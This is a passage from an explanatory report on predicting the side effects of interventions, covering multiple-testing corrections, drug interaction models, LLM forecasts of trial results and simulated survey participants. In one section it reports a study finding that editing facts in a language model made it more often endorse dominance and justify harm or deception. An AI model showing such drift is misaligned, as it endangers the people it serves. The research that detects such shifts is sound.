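The tests detect 10 × 0.8 = 8 of the 10 real effects and wrongly flag 190 × 0.05 = 9.5 of the 190 others. The council therefore gets about 17.5 findings, more than half of them false, even though every test was sound. Testing raises precision from 5% to 46%, which is a large improvement but still too low for the council to report the findings to the shopkeepers.

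A *correction for multiple tests* makes each test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each effect has to pass at 0.05/200 = 0.00025. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. Analysts sort the effects from smallest to largest *p-value*, the chance of data at least this extreme if the effect did not exist. They compare the smallest p-value with 1/200 of 0.05, the second smallest with 2/200 of 0.05, and so on. They accept the last effect that meets its threshold and every effect before it. This keeps the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among the accepted effects, at 5% or below.

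The averages below assume one-sided, independent tests with normally distributed errors.

| Rule | Real effects found | False findings | Data needed to find 8 real effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8 | 9.5 | what the council has |
| Bonferroni | 1.6 | 0.05 | about 3 times as much |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | about 2.5 | about 0.2 | about 2.2 times as much |

With the same data, either correction removes nearly all the false findings and most of the real ones. That is a bad tradeoff if missing a side effect is worse than raising a false alarm. In that case, a council might reasonably accept a false discovery rate of 20% or 30% at this stage and investigate the remaining findings more closely.

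Each implausible effect on the list makes the test stricter for the others. A longer list may include more of the real effects, but it also lowers the power to detect each one unless the analysts collect more data. No statistical correction can recover the six effects that were never listed.

### Side effects of changing a language model

Data are plentiful when the system being tested is a language model. Developers modify these models constantly, and a change with one purpose can alter other behaviour. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding such side effects without a list to start from, by comparing the original model with the modified one.

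1. *Match.* The researchers sort a bank of prompts into contexts, each a set of prompts on a similar subject, and give every prompt to both models.
2. *Propose.* For each context, a strong language model receives about 20 pairs of responses and writes one hypothesis about how the two models differ.
3. *Test.* A cheaper model receives the hypothesis and a response to a new prompt from the same context, without being told which model wrote it. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the description of the original model. It does this for 80 to 400 responses per hypothesis, half from each model.
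4. *Correct.* A Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranking of the two sets of scores, gives each hypothesis a p-value. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then decides which hypotheses pass, at a false discovery rate of 5%.
5. *Summarise.* A language model groups the surviving hypotheses into themes.

Step 3 needs new prompts because 20 pairs of responses will usually contain some accidental difference, and testing on the same 20 would seem to confirm it. The original model also provides the counterfactual, whereas a city that introduces a charge can't be compared with an identical city that has none.

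In this setting, researchers can roughly measure recall by planting a side effect and checking whether the method finds it. Pope and colleagues instructed a model to answer as a person with one of 36 traits, such as an interest in music or a belief in Hinduism. They ran the method on prompts about the other 35 traits, four times for each planted trait. In every run, at least one context produced a hypothesis that named the planted trait, and on average 65% of contexts did. The rate was 88% for a wish to influence the world but only 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, probably because the model rarely expressed that view even when told to.

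Nearly 99% of contexts produced a hypothesis that passed the test, but in about a third of contexts the passing hypothesis didn't name the trait. Most of these hypotheses described something related but vaguer. A hypothesis can pass by helping to tell the models apart, without identifying what changed.

The researchers then examined three real modifications. The table gives the number of hypotheses that passed, averaged over three runs. Persona contains statements about personality and values, BOLD contains unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

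| Modification | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

Training on reasoning produced step-by-step answers, as intended. It also made the model more likely to reject harm and favour human supervision, changes that nobody had asked for but most people would welcome. The ten edits had odder results. One changed a man's place of death to Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model then tended to drift into Albanian and Soviet politics, and it more often endorsed dominance and justified harm or deception. A conventional test that checks only the model's yes-or-no answers had shown almost no change.

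In the Harry Potter case, the side effects found depended heavily on the prompts. With only the Persona prompts, the researchers would have reported none. But on unfinished sentences about people, the modified model left blanks or made factual errors more often than the original. The damage was mild, and the best hypothesis had an *AUC* of 0.644, meaning that a response from the original model outscored one from the modified model about 64% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

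Small differences like this one also take more data to detect. To detect an AUC of 0.62 with 80% power, a single test needs 144 ratings, but a test strict enough to check 135 hypotheses at once needs up to 412. That is close to the threefold increase in the council's example.

Pope and colleagues note that the method samples typical responses, so it may miss rare failures and ones that need a hostile user. It also tests single replies, not conversations. The number of hypotheses that pass depends on the rating model. For the edited model, the average fell from 29 to 14 and 17 with two other raters, although the order of the three modifications stayed the same. A hypothesis often combines several differences, and the test can support the whole hypothesis without showing that each part is true. Nobody tested the themes separately, so the finding about dominance and deception still needs a direct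 test. Recall is unknown for the real modifications because no complete list of their side effects exists.

### Drug side effects and later reports

Drugs come closest to having a list of side effects, because doctors, patients and companies have reported suspected ones for decades. Researchers can train a model on the reports up to a given year and check which later reports it predicts.

*Modeling Polypharmacy Side Effects with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zitnik, Agrawal and Leskovec, 2018) introduced Decagon, an early graph-based method for predicting the side effects of taking two drugs together. Trials rarely test such pairs, and there are far too many to test them all. Decagon uses a network of 645 drugs and 19,085 proteins. Links join drugs to the proteins they act on, proteins to each other, and drugs to each other, with a separate kind of drug-to-drug link for each of 964 side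 effects. The model gives every drug a list of numbers and adjusts it using the drug's neighbours in the network and their neighbours. It then combines the numbers for two drugs into a probability for each side effect.

To test Decagon, Zitnik and colleagues hid a random tenth of the known links and mixed them with an equal number of random pairs with no reported link. Decagon distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.872. They also searched the literature for the ten most confident predictions that were absent from the data, and found support for five.

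The equal mixture overstates any method's precision, because most possible side effects of most pairs are not real. Suppose a model flags 80% of real effects and 10% of the others. With 100 of each, it flags 80 real effects and 10 false ones, so its precision is 89%. With 100 real effects and 2,000 others, it flags 80 real effects and 200 false ones, so its precision is 29%.

In *Robust prediction of drug combination side effects in realistic settings*, Jimenez and Paccanaro (2026) ran a harder test. They trained a newer model, DCSE, on reports up to 2009 and tested it on side effects that first appeared in reports from 2009 to 2014, keeping the real ratio of reported to unreported side effects. Precision, averaged over all levels of recall, fell from 87% to 90% on the usual tests to 22% for drug pairs with some known side effects and 27% for pairs with none on record. Guessing would score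 about 5% and 3%, respectively, so DCSE still helps a lot in deciding what to check first.

Jimenez and Paccanaro attribute the drop to the unequal mixture. The AUC, which does not depend on the mixture, supports their explanation because it fell only from about 0.92 to 0.87 and 0.90. Several rival models had a more serious problem. One of them, GMPNN, went from 0.90 to 0.67 on pairs with known side effects. Its usual test used random pairs as the negatives, and most of those were easy to rule out because they had no reported side effects of any kind. Decagon was left out of this comparison for technical reasons.

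For a new pair of drugs, the antidepressant fluoxetine and the migraine drug naratriptan, DCSE gave very high scores to nine symptoms, including tremor, anxiety and convulsions. Seven of them appeared in reports on the pair by 2014. Together, the symptoms suggest serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction that reference works list for this combination. DCSE could not predict the syndrome itself because its database has no entry for it. It also cannot predict anything about a drug that is absent from its training data, so it would be no use for the newly designed antibiotics.

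The later reports are an imperfect check on the predictions. A correct prediction counts as false if nobody has reported the side effect, and a false one may count as correct because a report does not prove that the drugs caused the symptom.

Tests on later reports are still uncommon. *Graph-Based Machine Learning for Predicting Drug–Drug Interactions*, a systematic review, found that few studies discuss leakage, where information about the answer reaches the model early, and that comparatively few test on interactions discovered after a cutoff date. *Hyperbolic heterogeneous graph learning for adverse drug reaction prediction* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.955 for single drugs, but this figure comes from cross-validation, which hides part of the data without regard to date. It should therefore be compared with DCSE's 0.92 on the usual tests rather than with DCSE's results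 on later reports.

This is difficult partly because many reference lists carry no dates, so nobody can tell what was known when. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset (2026)* describes a dated set of 110,823 links between drugs and side effects, covering thirty years of European regulation. A language model extracted the side effects from official product documents, and people checked its output for all 1,513 products.

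When researchers know the date each side effect was confirmed, they can measure a method's recall and precision directly. *Semantic Similarity‐Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* (Haguinet, Painter and colleagues, 2026) measured both for 69 drugs approved in the United States in 2015 and 2016, checking alerts against the side effects later added to the official labels. This was easier than predicting side effects before launch, because the methods used reports from patients already taking the drugs. The standard method raises an alert when a drug and a symptom occur together in reports more often than chance would explain. The new method also counts evidence from similar symptoms, so reports of swelling around the eye add to the evidence for swollen eyelids. It had a recall of 57.0% and a precision of 14.5%, compared with 50.1% and 16.1% for the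 standard method, and it caught real side effects more than five months earlier. A reviewer using it would still have to examine about seven alerts for each one that led to a label change, and 43% of the side effects added to labels would have had no alert.

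## How AI predicts the size of an effect

Once lower shop takings are on the council's list, someone has to estimate how far takings would fall. The surrogate models in the land-use and antibiotic searches were trained on at least tens of thousands of results, but the council has no such data on shops under a congestion charge. A language model may still give a useful estimate, because its training text covers shops, drivers and many past experiments on how people respond to prices.

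### Asking for a number or simulating the people

In the *direct method*, a language model predicts the effect from a description of the intervention. The council might ask how a £5 peak-hour charge would change average weekly takings per shop after six months, compared with no charge. The answer could be a loss of £90, with an 80% interval from a loss of £300 to a gain of £60. Takings have a standard deviation (SD) of £3,000 between shops, so the expected effect is −0.03 SD, with an interval from −0.10 to +0.02 SD.

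In the *simulation method*, the language model answers as many imagined people. Analysts write profiles for 1,000 residents, giving each one an age, a job, an income and a home address. The model then states how much each resident would spend in the centre in a week, with the charge and without it. The estimated effect is the difference between the two averages,

$$\hat\tau(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat y_i(d) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat y_i(0),$$

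where $\hat y_i(d)$ is the answer for resident $i$ under design $d$. If the residents spend £39 on average with the charge and £41 without it, the estimated effect is −£2 per resident.

A simulation can show who loses as well as how much. For example, the analysts could check how the charge affects the imagined cleaners who drive in at five in the morning. But the method only works for outcomes that people can report about themselves, which excludes air quality, for instance. The analysts also question each driver separately, so the answers don't account for what other drivers will do. If 300 of the 1,000 residents say they would drive in at half past six, before the charge starts, the roads would be full at that time and some of them would change their minds. The analysts would have to put the answers through the traffic simulation and ask again. With the direct method, they have to trust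 that the predicted number already accounts for such reactions.

### Forecasting trials from their plans

Economists often register a trial before running it by publishing a description of the intervention, the participants and the outcomes they will measure. Some add a longer *pre-analysis plan*. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) used these documents to test the direct method on trials whose results had just come out.

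Vivalt found 39 suitable papers that first reported their results in 2026, nearly all on randomised experiments. Their subjects include AI tutoring, HIV medication, job search and bans on phones in schools. Claude Opus 5 turned the plans into numerical questions without access to the results, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed the questions. Six language models without internet access then forecast a mean and several percentiles for each effect. Vivalt matched the questions to the reported results and converted everything into SD units. After she removed poor matches, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained.

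An accurate forecast is weak evidence of skill if the result was in the model's training data. Vivalt therefore tested each model only on papers that came out after its stated training cutoff. GPT-6 Astra's cutoff is 30 April 2026, so she tested it on 862 questions from the 21 papers released from May onwards. She also excluded any paper whose findings had appeared earlier in a talk, an abstract or the press.

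The main measure is the *mean squared error*. For each question, Vivalt took the difference between the forecast $f_i$ and the reported effect $\hat\tau_i$ and squared it. She averaged the squares within each paper and then across the $P$ papers, so that a paper with 300 questions counts no more than a paper with three:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{1}{n_p}\sum_{i \in p}\left(f_i-\hat\tau_i\right)^2.$$

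If a model forecasts 0.10 SD and the trial reports 0.25 SD, the squared error is 0.15² = 0.0225, which is about average for the models below. All figures are for the 21 papers released from May onward.

| Forecaster | Stated cutoff | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.021 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.023 |
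| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.030 |
| Mean effect in the other papers | – | 0.035 |
| Always zero | – | 0.040 |

Astra's error was 47% lower than that from always predicting zero, and 39% lower than that from predicting the mean effect in the other papers. These figures use squared errors, which give a lot of weight to large misses. Astra's advantage is smaller without squaring. It missed by 0.098 SD on average, about 20% less than the 0.122 SD from predicting the mean of the other papers. Its median error was 0.053 SD.

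Some of the remaining error comes from the trials, whose estimates differ from the true effects by chance because they have a limited number of participants. Even a perfect forecast of the true effect would therefore show some error. On the questions where Vivalt could calculate the expected size of this noise, subtracting it reduced Astra's error from 0.024 to 0.015. The noise may also help explain why Astra is barely ahead of Opus 4.6, a model with a much earlier cutoff.

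A council could usually average the results of earlier trials of the same policy instead. Vivalt estimated how well that works using an older collection of 635 evaluations of development programmes, repeatedly predicting one study from the others on the same intervention and outcome. The mean squared error was 0.095, but effects in the older studies were larger. After she rescaled them to match the 21 new papers, the error was 0.035. Astra's error of 0.021 is lower, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). A forecast from a good description therefore seems at least roughly as accurate as an average of past trials, and it is available even when there are no past trials.

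Each model's 10th and 90th percentiles formed an 80% interval, which should contain the actual effect about 80% of the time. For five of the models, the intervals contained it between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time, close enough to 80% that chance could explain the difference. GPT-5.1's intervals contained it only 65.3% of the time, so that model was overconfident. Forecasts with wider intervals also tended to have larger errors, so the council could use interval width to decide which side effects to investigate first.

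### How people do at the same task

It makes sense to compare AI with human forecasters, because a council without a trial would otherwise ask its advisers. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) examines 53,298 forecasts that people made on a public platform about the results of 100 social science projects posted between 2020 and 2024. Results were available for 66 of the projects. People overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast for a project was still quite predictive of the actual result.

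Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the field of the study made no difference. More confident forecasters were less accurate. A council that asks five retail experts about its charge should therefore average their answers instead of following the one who sounds most confident.

Simple models would be an even cheaper source of forecasts. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found that behavioural scientists consistently did no better than simple rules and models, and often did worse. The scientists overestimated how well behavioural interventions work, which is a problem in people who advise governments on them.

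Vivalt did not put her questions to people, so her study cannot establish whether the language models would have beaten them. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, compared GPT-4 with 119 experts on one large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual effects, compared with 0.87 for the experts' combined forecasts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. One experiment is limited evidence, and a correlation does not show whether the predicted sizes are right, because forecasts that were all exactly twice the true effect would still have a correlation of 1.

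Language models may have a clearer advantage in their intervals. In Vivalt's study, a wide interval from a model was a useful warning, whereas confidence in a human forecaster was a bad sign. The two results are not quite comparable, because the human result compares forecasters with each other and the model result compares questions. Still, the models' intervals give a council some help in deciding which forecasts to distrust.

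### Why side effects could be harder

Vivalt's results are encouraging for using AI to predict the effects that researchers set out to study, but they are weaker evidence about side effects.

The questions cover secondary outcomes and subgroups as well as the main results, but they leave out any side effect that researchers didn't plan to measure. Opus 5 wrote 14,103 questions, and Vivalt could match 5,307 of them to a number in a paper. Further checks reduced these to 1,459, about a tenth of the original total. Most of the others were probably dropped for mundane reasons, such as a missing standard deviation or a slightly different time period. But their forecasts remain untested, so nobody knows whether they were as accurate.

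When Vivalt arranged the outcomes so that an increase was always an improvement, relatively few results or forecasts were negative. A model could do well on such a sample and still predict harm poorly. A council would learn more from separate scores for the harmful effects, although there may be too few of these effects for the scores to be reliable.

Randomised trials also miss some side effects because they compare people who received an intervention with people who did not. If a training course helps its graduates take jobs that would otherwise have gone to people in the control group, the trial will overstate the benefit and will not measure the harm. A congestion charge raises the same problem, because drivers who avoid the zone slow down traffic on the roads outside it. Even if a language model predicts trial results accurately, it may not be able to predict side effects of this kind.

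The descriptions were also unusually good. Vivalt selected studies with detailed plans, and the models tended to do better with longer plans, although this varied between models. Three of the 21 papers released from May onward, which supplied 611 of the 862 questions, had plans that included findings from a pilot study. These papers had little influence on the main result because each paper counts equally. Without them, Astra's error was 0.023, compared with 0.044 for always predicting zero. But an AI system that generates 1,000 designs for a charge will describe each one in a few lines, with no pilot findings.

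An error that is small for the intended effect can be large for a side effect. In the invented city, Astra's median error of 0.053 SD would be about half a minute of journey time, which hardly matters if the charge saves four minutes. For shop takings, it would be about £160 a week. Design B loses £90 and design D loses £210, so an error of that size could put either on the wrong side of a £100 limit.

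Finally, a good average can hide a disaster. Suppose a model forecasts 100 side effects. It misses 99 of them by 0.05 SD each. For the last one it predicts no effect, but the harm turns out to be a full standard deviation. Its mean squared error is

$$\frac{99 \times 0.05^2 + 1^2}{100} \approx 0.012,$$

which is well below Astra's 0.021. Its median error of 0.05 SD is also slightly better than Astra's. Coverage would not expose the problem either, because an 80% interval is supposed to miss one result in five, and it can miss by any distance.

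The council could ask for the 1st percentile as well as the 10th, and rank the designs by how bad they might be. This could change the shortlist substantially. When Vivalt ranked effects by their 90th percentile instead of their mean, between 21% and 40% of the top tenth changed, depending on the model. She was looking for the chance of a large effect, but the same calculation works for harm. However, nobody has checked whether about 1% of outcomes actually fall below a model's 1st percentile, and a check would need many hundreds of outcomes to include even a handful that low.

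### Simulated participants

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran the best-known test of the simulation method, reported in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*. They used 70 survey experiments from the United States, with more than 119,000 participants. According to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article in the German newspaper taz, they gave GPT-4 each study's design, the answer scales and profiles of fictional participants. Each profile stated the person's age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and general outlook. GPT-4 then answered the survey as each of these people.

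The simulated effects closely matched the real ones in direction but were about twice as large. Human forecasts showed the same pattern. La Nueva España's *Inteligencia artificial y encuestas electorales* (2026) explains that GPT-4 was also good at ranking, and could usually identify which of two slogans would produce the stronger reaction.

A simulation that inflates only some effects can lead the council to pick the wrong design, even if it ranks all the designs correctly on each effect. Suppose the council values a minute saved at £200 of weekly takings per shop. Design D is then the best of the five designs in the earlier table, with a score of 4.5 − 210/200 = 3.45. If the simulation predicts the minutes correctly but doubles every loss of takings, design D's score falls to 2.4 and design B wins with 2.6. If it doubled every effect instead, the council could correct the estimates by halving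 them.

The errors may be uneven. taz reports that the predictions were much less accurate for a further 15 large studies with field experiments. In a survey experiment, people read something and answer questions about it, whereas in a field experiment researchers measure what people do in ordinary life, which is what a congestion charge is meant to change.

Other studies with language models give similarly mixed results. *The AI interviewer* summarises two of them. Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the *interactions*, where the size of one effect depends on something else. If a charge hurts low-paid commuters more than well-paid ones, that is an interaction, so the 47% figure is more relevant to a council that wants to know which groups a side effect would hit. Chen and colleagues report about 78% accuracy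 in predicting the results of 276 field experiments. This is better than the taz account would suggest, but this kind of accuracy figure doesn't measure how far off the predicted sizes were.

### Digital twins

Some researchers build *digital twins*, which are simulated versions of particular people. They might give a language model one person's answers to several hundred survey questions and ask it to predict that person's answer to a new one. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews one such project, Twin-2K-500. Its twins predicted people's answers better than random guessing but reproduced only some of the patterns found in experiments with the real participants. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026), a news report, describes a newer study in which digital twins did not yet replicate the views of the individuals they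 were modelled on.

Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) use the term more narrowly in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*. According to Vivalt's summary, they predict what would have happened to participants in workforce training programmes without the training. If a trainee earns £30,000 a year after a course and her twin is predicted to earn £27,000, the estimated effect is £3,000 a year. Only the £27,000 is a prediction, because the researchers can measure what she actually earns.

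This removes one source of error, but it also prevents the method from screening programmes that nobody has tried. It suits the later stage, when a council has adopted a charge and wants to know its effect. Any error in the counterfactual still carries over into the estimate. If the trainee would have earned £29,000 without the course, the true effect is £1,000 and the estimate is three times that, even though the twin's earnings were only 7% too low. Social Finance's *Using Big Data to Understand What Works* also mentions Opportunity Insights, the research group that published the paper, and describes a continuing project to evaluate training by *matching*, which compares participants with similar people outside the programme.

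### Realistic answers and accurate effects

As the trainee example suggests, a simulation can describe people well and still mispredict how they would change.

Suppose a charge would reduce each resident's weekly spending in the centre by £2. One simulation gets everybody's spending wrong by £15, but each person's error is the same with and without the charge, so the errors cancel and the estimated effect is exactly −£2. Another simulation overstates everyone's spending by £5 without the charge and understates it by £5 with the charge, so its estimate is −£12, six times too large. Comparing simulated spending with real spending would favour the second simulation because its errors are smaller, even though its estimate of the effect is worse.

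This matters because analysts can usually check only realism in advance. The council can compare its imagined residents with a survey of real ones, but until the charge is introduced, it can't check whether both respond to it in the same way.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether LLMs that give realistic answers also estimate treatment effects accurately. They used a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Each participant was in a control group or received one of 11 interventions, such as reading about the scientific consensus or writing a letter to future generations. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and a real action that let participants earn the planting of up to eight trees. Li and Ji put all three outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100.

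Li and Ji gave each participant's profile to three language models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). If the participant had received an intervention, the prompt also included its text. The models then answered the questions as that participant. For comparison, Li and Ji fitted two kinds of linear regression to the same background data. They measured the average error on individual answers, which is their main test of realism, and on the effects of the interventions.

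| Method | Error on individual answers (points) | Error on effects (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, basic prompt | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Language models, examples from similar people | 22.8 to 25.0 | higher than basic in 8 of 9 comparisons |
| Language models, reasoning from values to action | mixed changes | 5.4 to 5.8 |
| Linear regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

With the basic prompt, the language models' answers were about as realistic as the regressions', but their errors on the effects were twice as large. Part of that gap arose because Li and Ji fitted a separate regression for each intervention, using the answers of people who had received it. A council considering a new charge has no such answers, so it could not use the regressions. The comparison is therefore more useful for judging whether realism is a good test than for deciding which method a council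 should choose.

The observed effects are also noisy. Dividing 59,508 participants among 62 countries and 12 groups leaves an average of about 80 people per group in each country, so some of the measured error for every method comes from chance in the experiment.

Choosing the prompt that best predicts individual answers can make the estimated effects less accurate, which is worrying for anyone who wants to use simulations. Li and Ji chose prompts the way a practitioner would have to, by testing them on 5,093 people from the control group. For all three models, the prompt with the lowest error on individual answers was one that included real answers from six similar people. But this prompt made the estimated effects worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For the action outcome, the error in the estimated effect rose from 16.4 to 36.7 points with Gemini and from 8.4 to 44.2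 with Claude. This happened even though the six people came from the same experimental group as the person being simulated, so the prompts for treated participants included real answers from others who had received the same intervention.

A different prompt asked the model to work out a person's values, beliefs and sense of duty before predicting their answers. This prompt reduced the error on effects in eight of the nine combinations, and its overall error was not far above the regressions'. So the simulation method can do fairly well with the right prompt. But this prompt did not consistently score better on the realism check, and nobody would have known to choose it without the experiment's results.

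The realism of the answers was no better a guide to which countries' effect estimates could be trusted. Across countries, the correlation between error in the answers and error in the effects was only 0.10. With GPT-4o-mini, the ten countries with the most realistic answers and the ten with the most accurate effects had three countries in common. Li and Ji also found no consistent relationship in two smaller climate experiments, one with 5,948 participants in 12 countries and the other with 14,837 in 27.

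One likely cause is that the models tie actions too closely to opinions. Belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with the tree-planting task among the real participants, compared with 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's basic simulation. Such a model will tend to predict that a message that changes people's minds also changes their behaviour, although real people often agree with a message and carry on as before. In the congestion-charge city, it could predict that drivers who approve of the charge will take the bus.

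Li and Ji tested this further by rewriting the interventions. When they reversed the argument of the message about scientific consensus, GPT-4o-mini's overestimate of its effect on belief fell by 4.5 points, as one would expect, but the estimates for action rose or fell with no clear relation to the argument. The close link between belief and action cannot be the whole explanation, however, because it was strongest, at 0.75, with the reasoning prompt, which gave the most accurate estimates of effects. Telling the model to treat attitudes and actions separately also made the estimates for action worse for all three messages tested.

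### Why the studies can all be right

Vivalt found that language models forecast effects well, Ashokkumar and colleagues found that they predicted the right direction but twice the actual size, and Li and Ji found large errors. These results are compatible because the studies used different models, asked them for different things, and compared their answers with different alternatives.

Differences between the models probably explain much of this. Vivalt's models include some of the strongest of 2026. Li and Ji used small, cheap models, two of them from 2024, and say that larger or newer ones might behave differently. GPT-4 is older still. The errors in Li and Ji's study are therefore a poor guide to the errors a current frontier model would make. Their argument about realism does not depend on the model in the same way, since a better simulation could still make different errors with and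 without an intervention. Only a comparison with measured effects can show whether those errors would be smaller.

The studies also compare forecasts with different baselines. Vivalt tested whether models could beat a forecast of zero and the average of other studies. Li and Ji tested whether models could match regressions that used data from the experiment being predicted, so the same forecasts could pass Vivalt's test and fail Li and Ji's.

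It may also matter whether a language model states an effect directly or simulates people's responses. A model that states the effect directly can use the many examples in its training text of interventions that did less than their designers hoped. A simulation doesn't use that knowledge, because each imagined person only responds to a persuasive message, and the researchers add up the responses. This would explain why GPT-4's simulated effects were twice as large as the real ones, while Vivalt's newest models exaggerated only slightly. A line fitted to Astra's forecasts and the reported effects had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would be ideal. But neither Vivalt nor Li and Ji ran both methods with the same model on the same experiments, so the difference could equally be due to the newer models.

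How much these problems should concern a council depends on how it will use the numbers. Chou and colleagues, most of whom work at technology companies that run many experiments, argue that evidence has to be tested for its intended use. A model used to screen ideas has to separate promising ones from poor ones but doesn't need exact sizes, while a model used to support a launch decision has to estimate the size of the benefits and harms reliably. They agree on this principle but disagree among themselves about whether simulated evidence can ever replace an experiment on real people. Li and Ji are more cautious and recommend using simulated effects only to suggest hypotheses or screen designs until someone has checked them against measured effects.

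The council could reasonably use predicted takings to discard the worst of its 1,000 designs, but it should not rely on them to tell whether design B loses £90 or £110 a week. To test the predictions, it could run its prompts on cities that already charge drivers and compare the predicted change in takings with the best available estimate of the real change. It would learn more from this than from checking whether its imagined shoppers answer a survey as real shoppers do.

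## Why predicting what follows a choice differs from predicting what it causes

When the council tests its prompts on cities that already charge drivers, it can ask for two kinds of forecast. A *conditional forecast* predicts what people will observe in the places that choose an option, as in "How likely are takings to fall in a city that adopts a charge?" A *causal forecast* predicts the difference the option itself would make, as in "How much would a charge change the chance that takings fall?"

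Write $A$ for "the city adopts the charge" and $Y$ for "takings fall". The conditional forecast is $P(Y \mid A)$, the probability of $Y$ among cities that adopt the charge for whatever reason. The causal forecast uses $P(Y \mid \operatorname{do}(A))$, where *do* means that someone imposes the charge from outside and leaves everything that came before it unchanged. The effect of the charge is then

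$$P(Y \mid \operatorname{do}(A)) - P(Y \mid \operatorname{do}(\text{not } A)).$$

In a randomised trial, the two kinds of probability are equal because a lottery decides who gets the intervention, so the trial forecasts that Vivalt scored count as causal. Cities don't adopt charges by lottery, so the two probabilities can differ when forecasting what happens after a city adopts one.

### A charge that does nothing and looks protective

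Suppose 200 cities are considering a charge on drivers that has no effect on trade. Trade is weak in 100 of the cities and strong in the other 100. Councils in the weak-trade cities are nervous about charging drivers, so only 20% of them adopt the charge, compared with 60% in the strong-trade cities. Over the next year, shop takings fall in 70% of the weak-trade cities and 20% of the strong-trade ones, whether or not they adopted the charge.

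| State of trade | Cities with the charge | Takings fall | Cities without it | Takings fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20 | 14 | 80 | 56 |
| Strong | 60 | 12 | 40 | 8 |
| All | 80 | 26 (32.5%) | 120 | 64 (53.3%) |

Takings fall in 32.5% of the cities with the charge and 53.3% of the others, so a charge that has no effect on takings appears to protect shops. The state of trade is a *confounder*, a common cause of both the choice and the outcome. It could also hide a real harm. If the charge raised the chance of a fall by ten percentage points in every city, takings would fall in 42.5% of the adopting cities. That is below 53.3%, so the charge would still look protective.

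The 32.5% figure is correct as a conditional forecast and would be perfectly calibrated. Ordinary scoring can't detect the council's mistake because it lies in how the council interprets the figure.

The causal figure comes from forecasting within each state of trade $z$ and then averaging over how common each state is among all cities:

$$P(Y \mid \operatorname{do}(A)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid A, z)\,P(z) = 0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.45.$$

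The sum for cities without the charge is the same, so the effect is zero. The conditional forecast weights the states differently because only a quarter of the adopting cities have weak trade, which gives 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.325.

A language model can produce a gap like this even when its reasoning is sensible. In its post *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, describes asking Claude Opus 5 about a law pausing the training of the most advanced AI systems. The model's forecast was a 62% chance of an AI disaster costing over a billion dollars if the law passed, and an 8% chance if it did not. It also gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing. Its reasoning was that Congress would probably pass the law only after some great shock, which would also make large damages likely. A policymaker who saw only the 62% and 8% would wrongly conclude that the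 pause itself makes a disaster much more likely.

### Forecasting within each background condition

People can't do the averaging above for many background conditions at once. With ten yes-or-no conditions, such as weak trade, a recent election or a new shopping centre nearby, there are 1,024 combinations. The blogger Scott Alexander, reporting conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, which tests human and AI forecasters, points out that an AI forecaster would need only some extra computing to average over them all. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that at least one company already tries something similar, but that there are no studies of how well it works.

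The method fails if the list of conditions leaves out a common cause. Suppose that in half of the 100 weak-trade cities, a large employer is about to leave. The councils know this, but the forecaster doesn't. Takings fall in 90% of those cities and in 50% of the other weak-trade cities, so the average is still 70%. Only 10% of the councils about to lose an employer adopt the charge, compared with 30% of the others. Among weak-trade cities, takings then fall in 60% of those with the charge and 72.5% of those without. The useless charge still looks protective, even though the forecaster has allowed for the state of trade.

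Adding every available condition isn't safe either. If the charge hurts shops by keeping drivers away, comparing cities with equal numbers of drivers after the charge would leave out the loss the council wants to know about. The conditions have to describe the city before the decision. Some combinations of conditions will be so rare among real cities with charges that the forecast for them is a guess, even if it averages 1,024 guesses from a model.

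### Choosing by lottery

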